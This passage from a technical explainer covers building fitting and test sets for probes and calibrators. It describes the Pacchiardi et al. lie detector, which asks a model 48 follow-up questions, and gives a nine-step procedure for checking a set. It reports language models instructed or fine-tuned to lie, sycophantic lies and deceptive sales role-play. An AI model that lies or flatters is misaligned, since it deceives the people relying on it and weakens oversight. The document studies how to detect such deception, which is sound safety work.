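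Matching helps the probe learn the right property, but it makes the fitting set less like the target questions. Half the examples in the fitting set may be positive, and combinations that are rare among the target questions become common. Calibrating the probe therefore requires a separate set with a natural mix of questions, or known weights to correct for the difference. Matching also doesn't remove shortcuts that nobody suspected, which is one reason to vary the scenarios as well.

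### Choosing follow-up questions

Some classifiers have no access to a model's activations and rely on its answers to follow-up questions. The researcher must choose these questions as well as the examples used to fit the classifier.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector of this kind. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 were about lying, 10 were factual and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They asked each question from the same point in the conversation, so earlier follow-up answers couldn't influence later ones. A logistic regression used the 48 answers to predict whether the statement was a lie.

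A follow-up question is useful if the model answers it differently after a lie than after an honest statement. Even a small difference can be enough if many questions are combined. Suppose a model says "yes" to each question 70% of the time after a lie and 50% of the time after the truth. One question alone has an AUROC of only 0.60. If the answers to 48 questions were independent, the number of "yes" answers would have an AUROC of about 0.98. Real answers are correlated, so the gain is smaller. For the same reason, 48 rewordings of one question would add much less than 48 different questions.

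Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their questions without tuning them and found that questions from any one of the three categories were enough to build a strong lie detector. They fitted the detector only on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, instructed to lie about factual questions, but it also worked on other models, on sycophantic lies and on lies told in role-played sales conversations. It also worked on models fine-tuned to lie without being instructed to. This is evidence that the detector doesn't just detect the instruction to lie, which remains in the conversation when the follow-up questions are asked.

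The researchers counted a false answer as a lie only if the model normally answered that question correctly, so their detector was not fitted to recognise honest mistakes. Predicting errors would require follow-up answers for questions the model doesn't know. Selecting the best questions from a long list could improve the results, but the selection needs separate data, because some useless questions will look good by chance.

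### A procedure for building and checking a set

These methods can be combined in the following order. "Tested" means that an experiment supports the step for probes or calibrators. "Partly tested" means that the evidence covers only a related task or some of the cases.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw a random sample of the target questions and set part of it aside as the test set. | Recommended. Experiments on difficulty show the harm when calibration questions don't match the target. |
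| 2. List possible shortcuts and match the fitting set on them. | Partly tested. Matching helped with negation and with irrelevant properties of reviews, but some dependence remained. |
| 3. Try to predict the labels from length, wording and other visible features. If this works, revise the set. | Tested as a way to detect shortcuts. It can't rule out those it doesn't measure. |
| 4. Sort the remaining questions by repeated sampling, preferably with a different model, and label some from every band. | Partly tested. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate accuracy, not to fit calibrators. |
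| 5. Record each question's chance of selection and use weights for the calibrator and for any overall average. | Partly tested. Weights worked for linear regression and for measuring loss on classification tasks, but individual weights failed on generated answers. |
| 6. Fit the probe and the calibrator on separate questions. | Recommended in standard guidance, since scores on the fitting set are too confident. |
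| 7. Count the errors among high-scoring answers and check their labels by hand. If there are none in $n$ random cases, treat $3/n$ as the upper limit on their rate. | Recommended. The limit follows from probability theory. |
| 8. Leave one kind of question out of the fitting and calibration sets, and test on it. | Tested. Such tests have exposed failures that held-out questions of the same kind did not. |
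| 9. Measure ranking, calibration and the error rate in each band on the untouched test set. | Recommended. A good average can hide errors in one band. |
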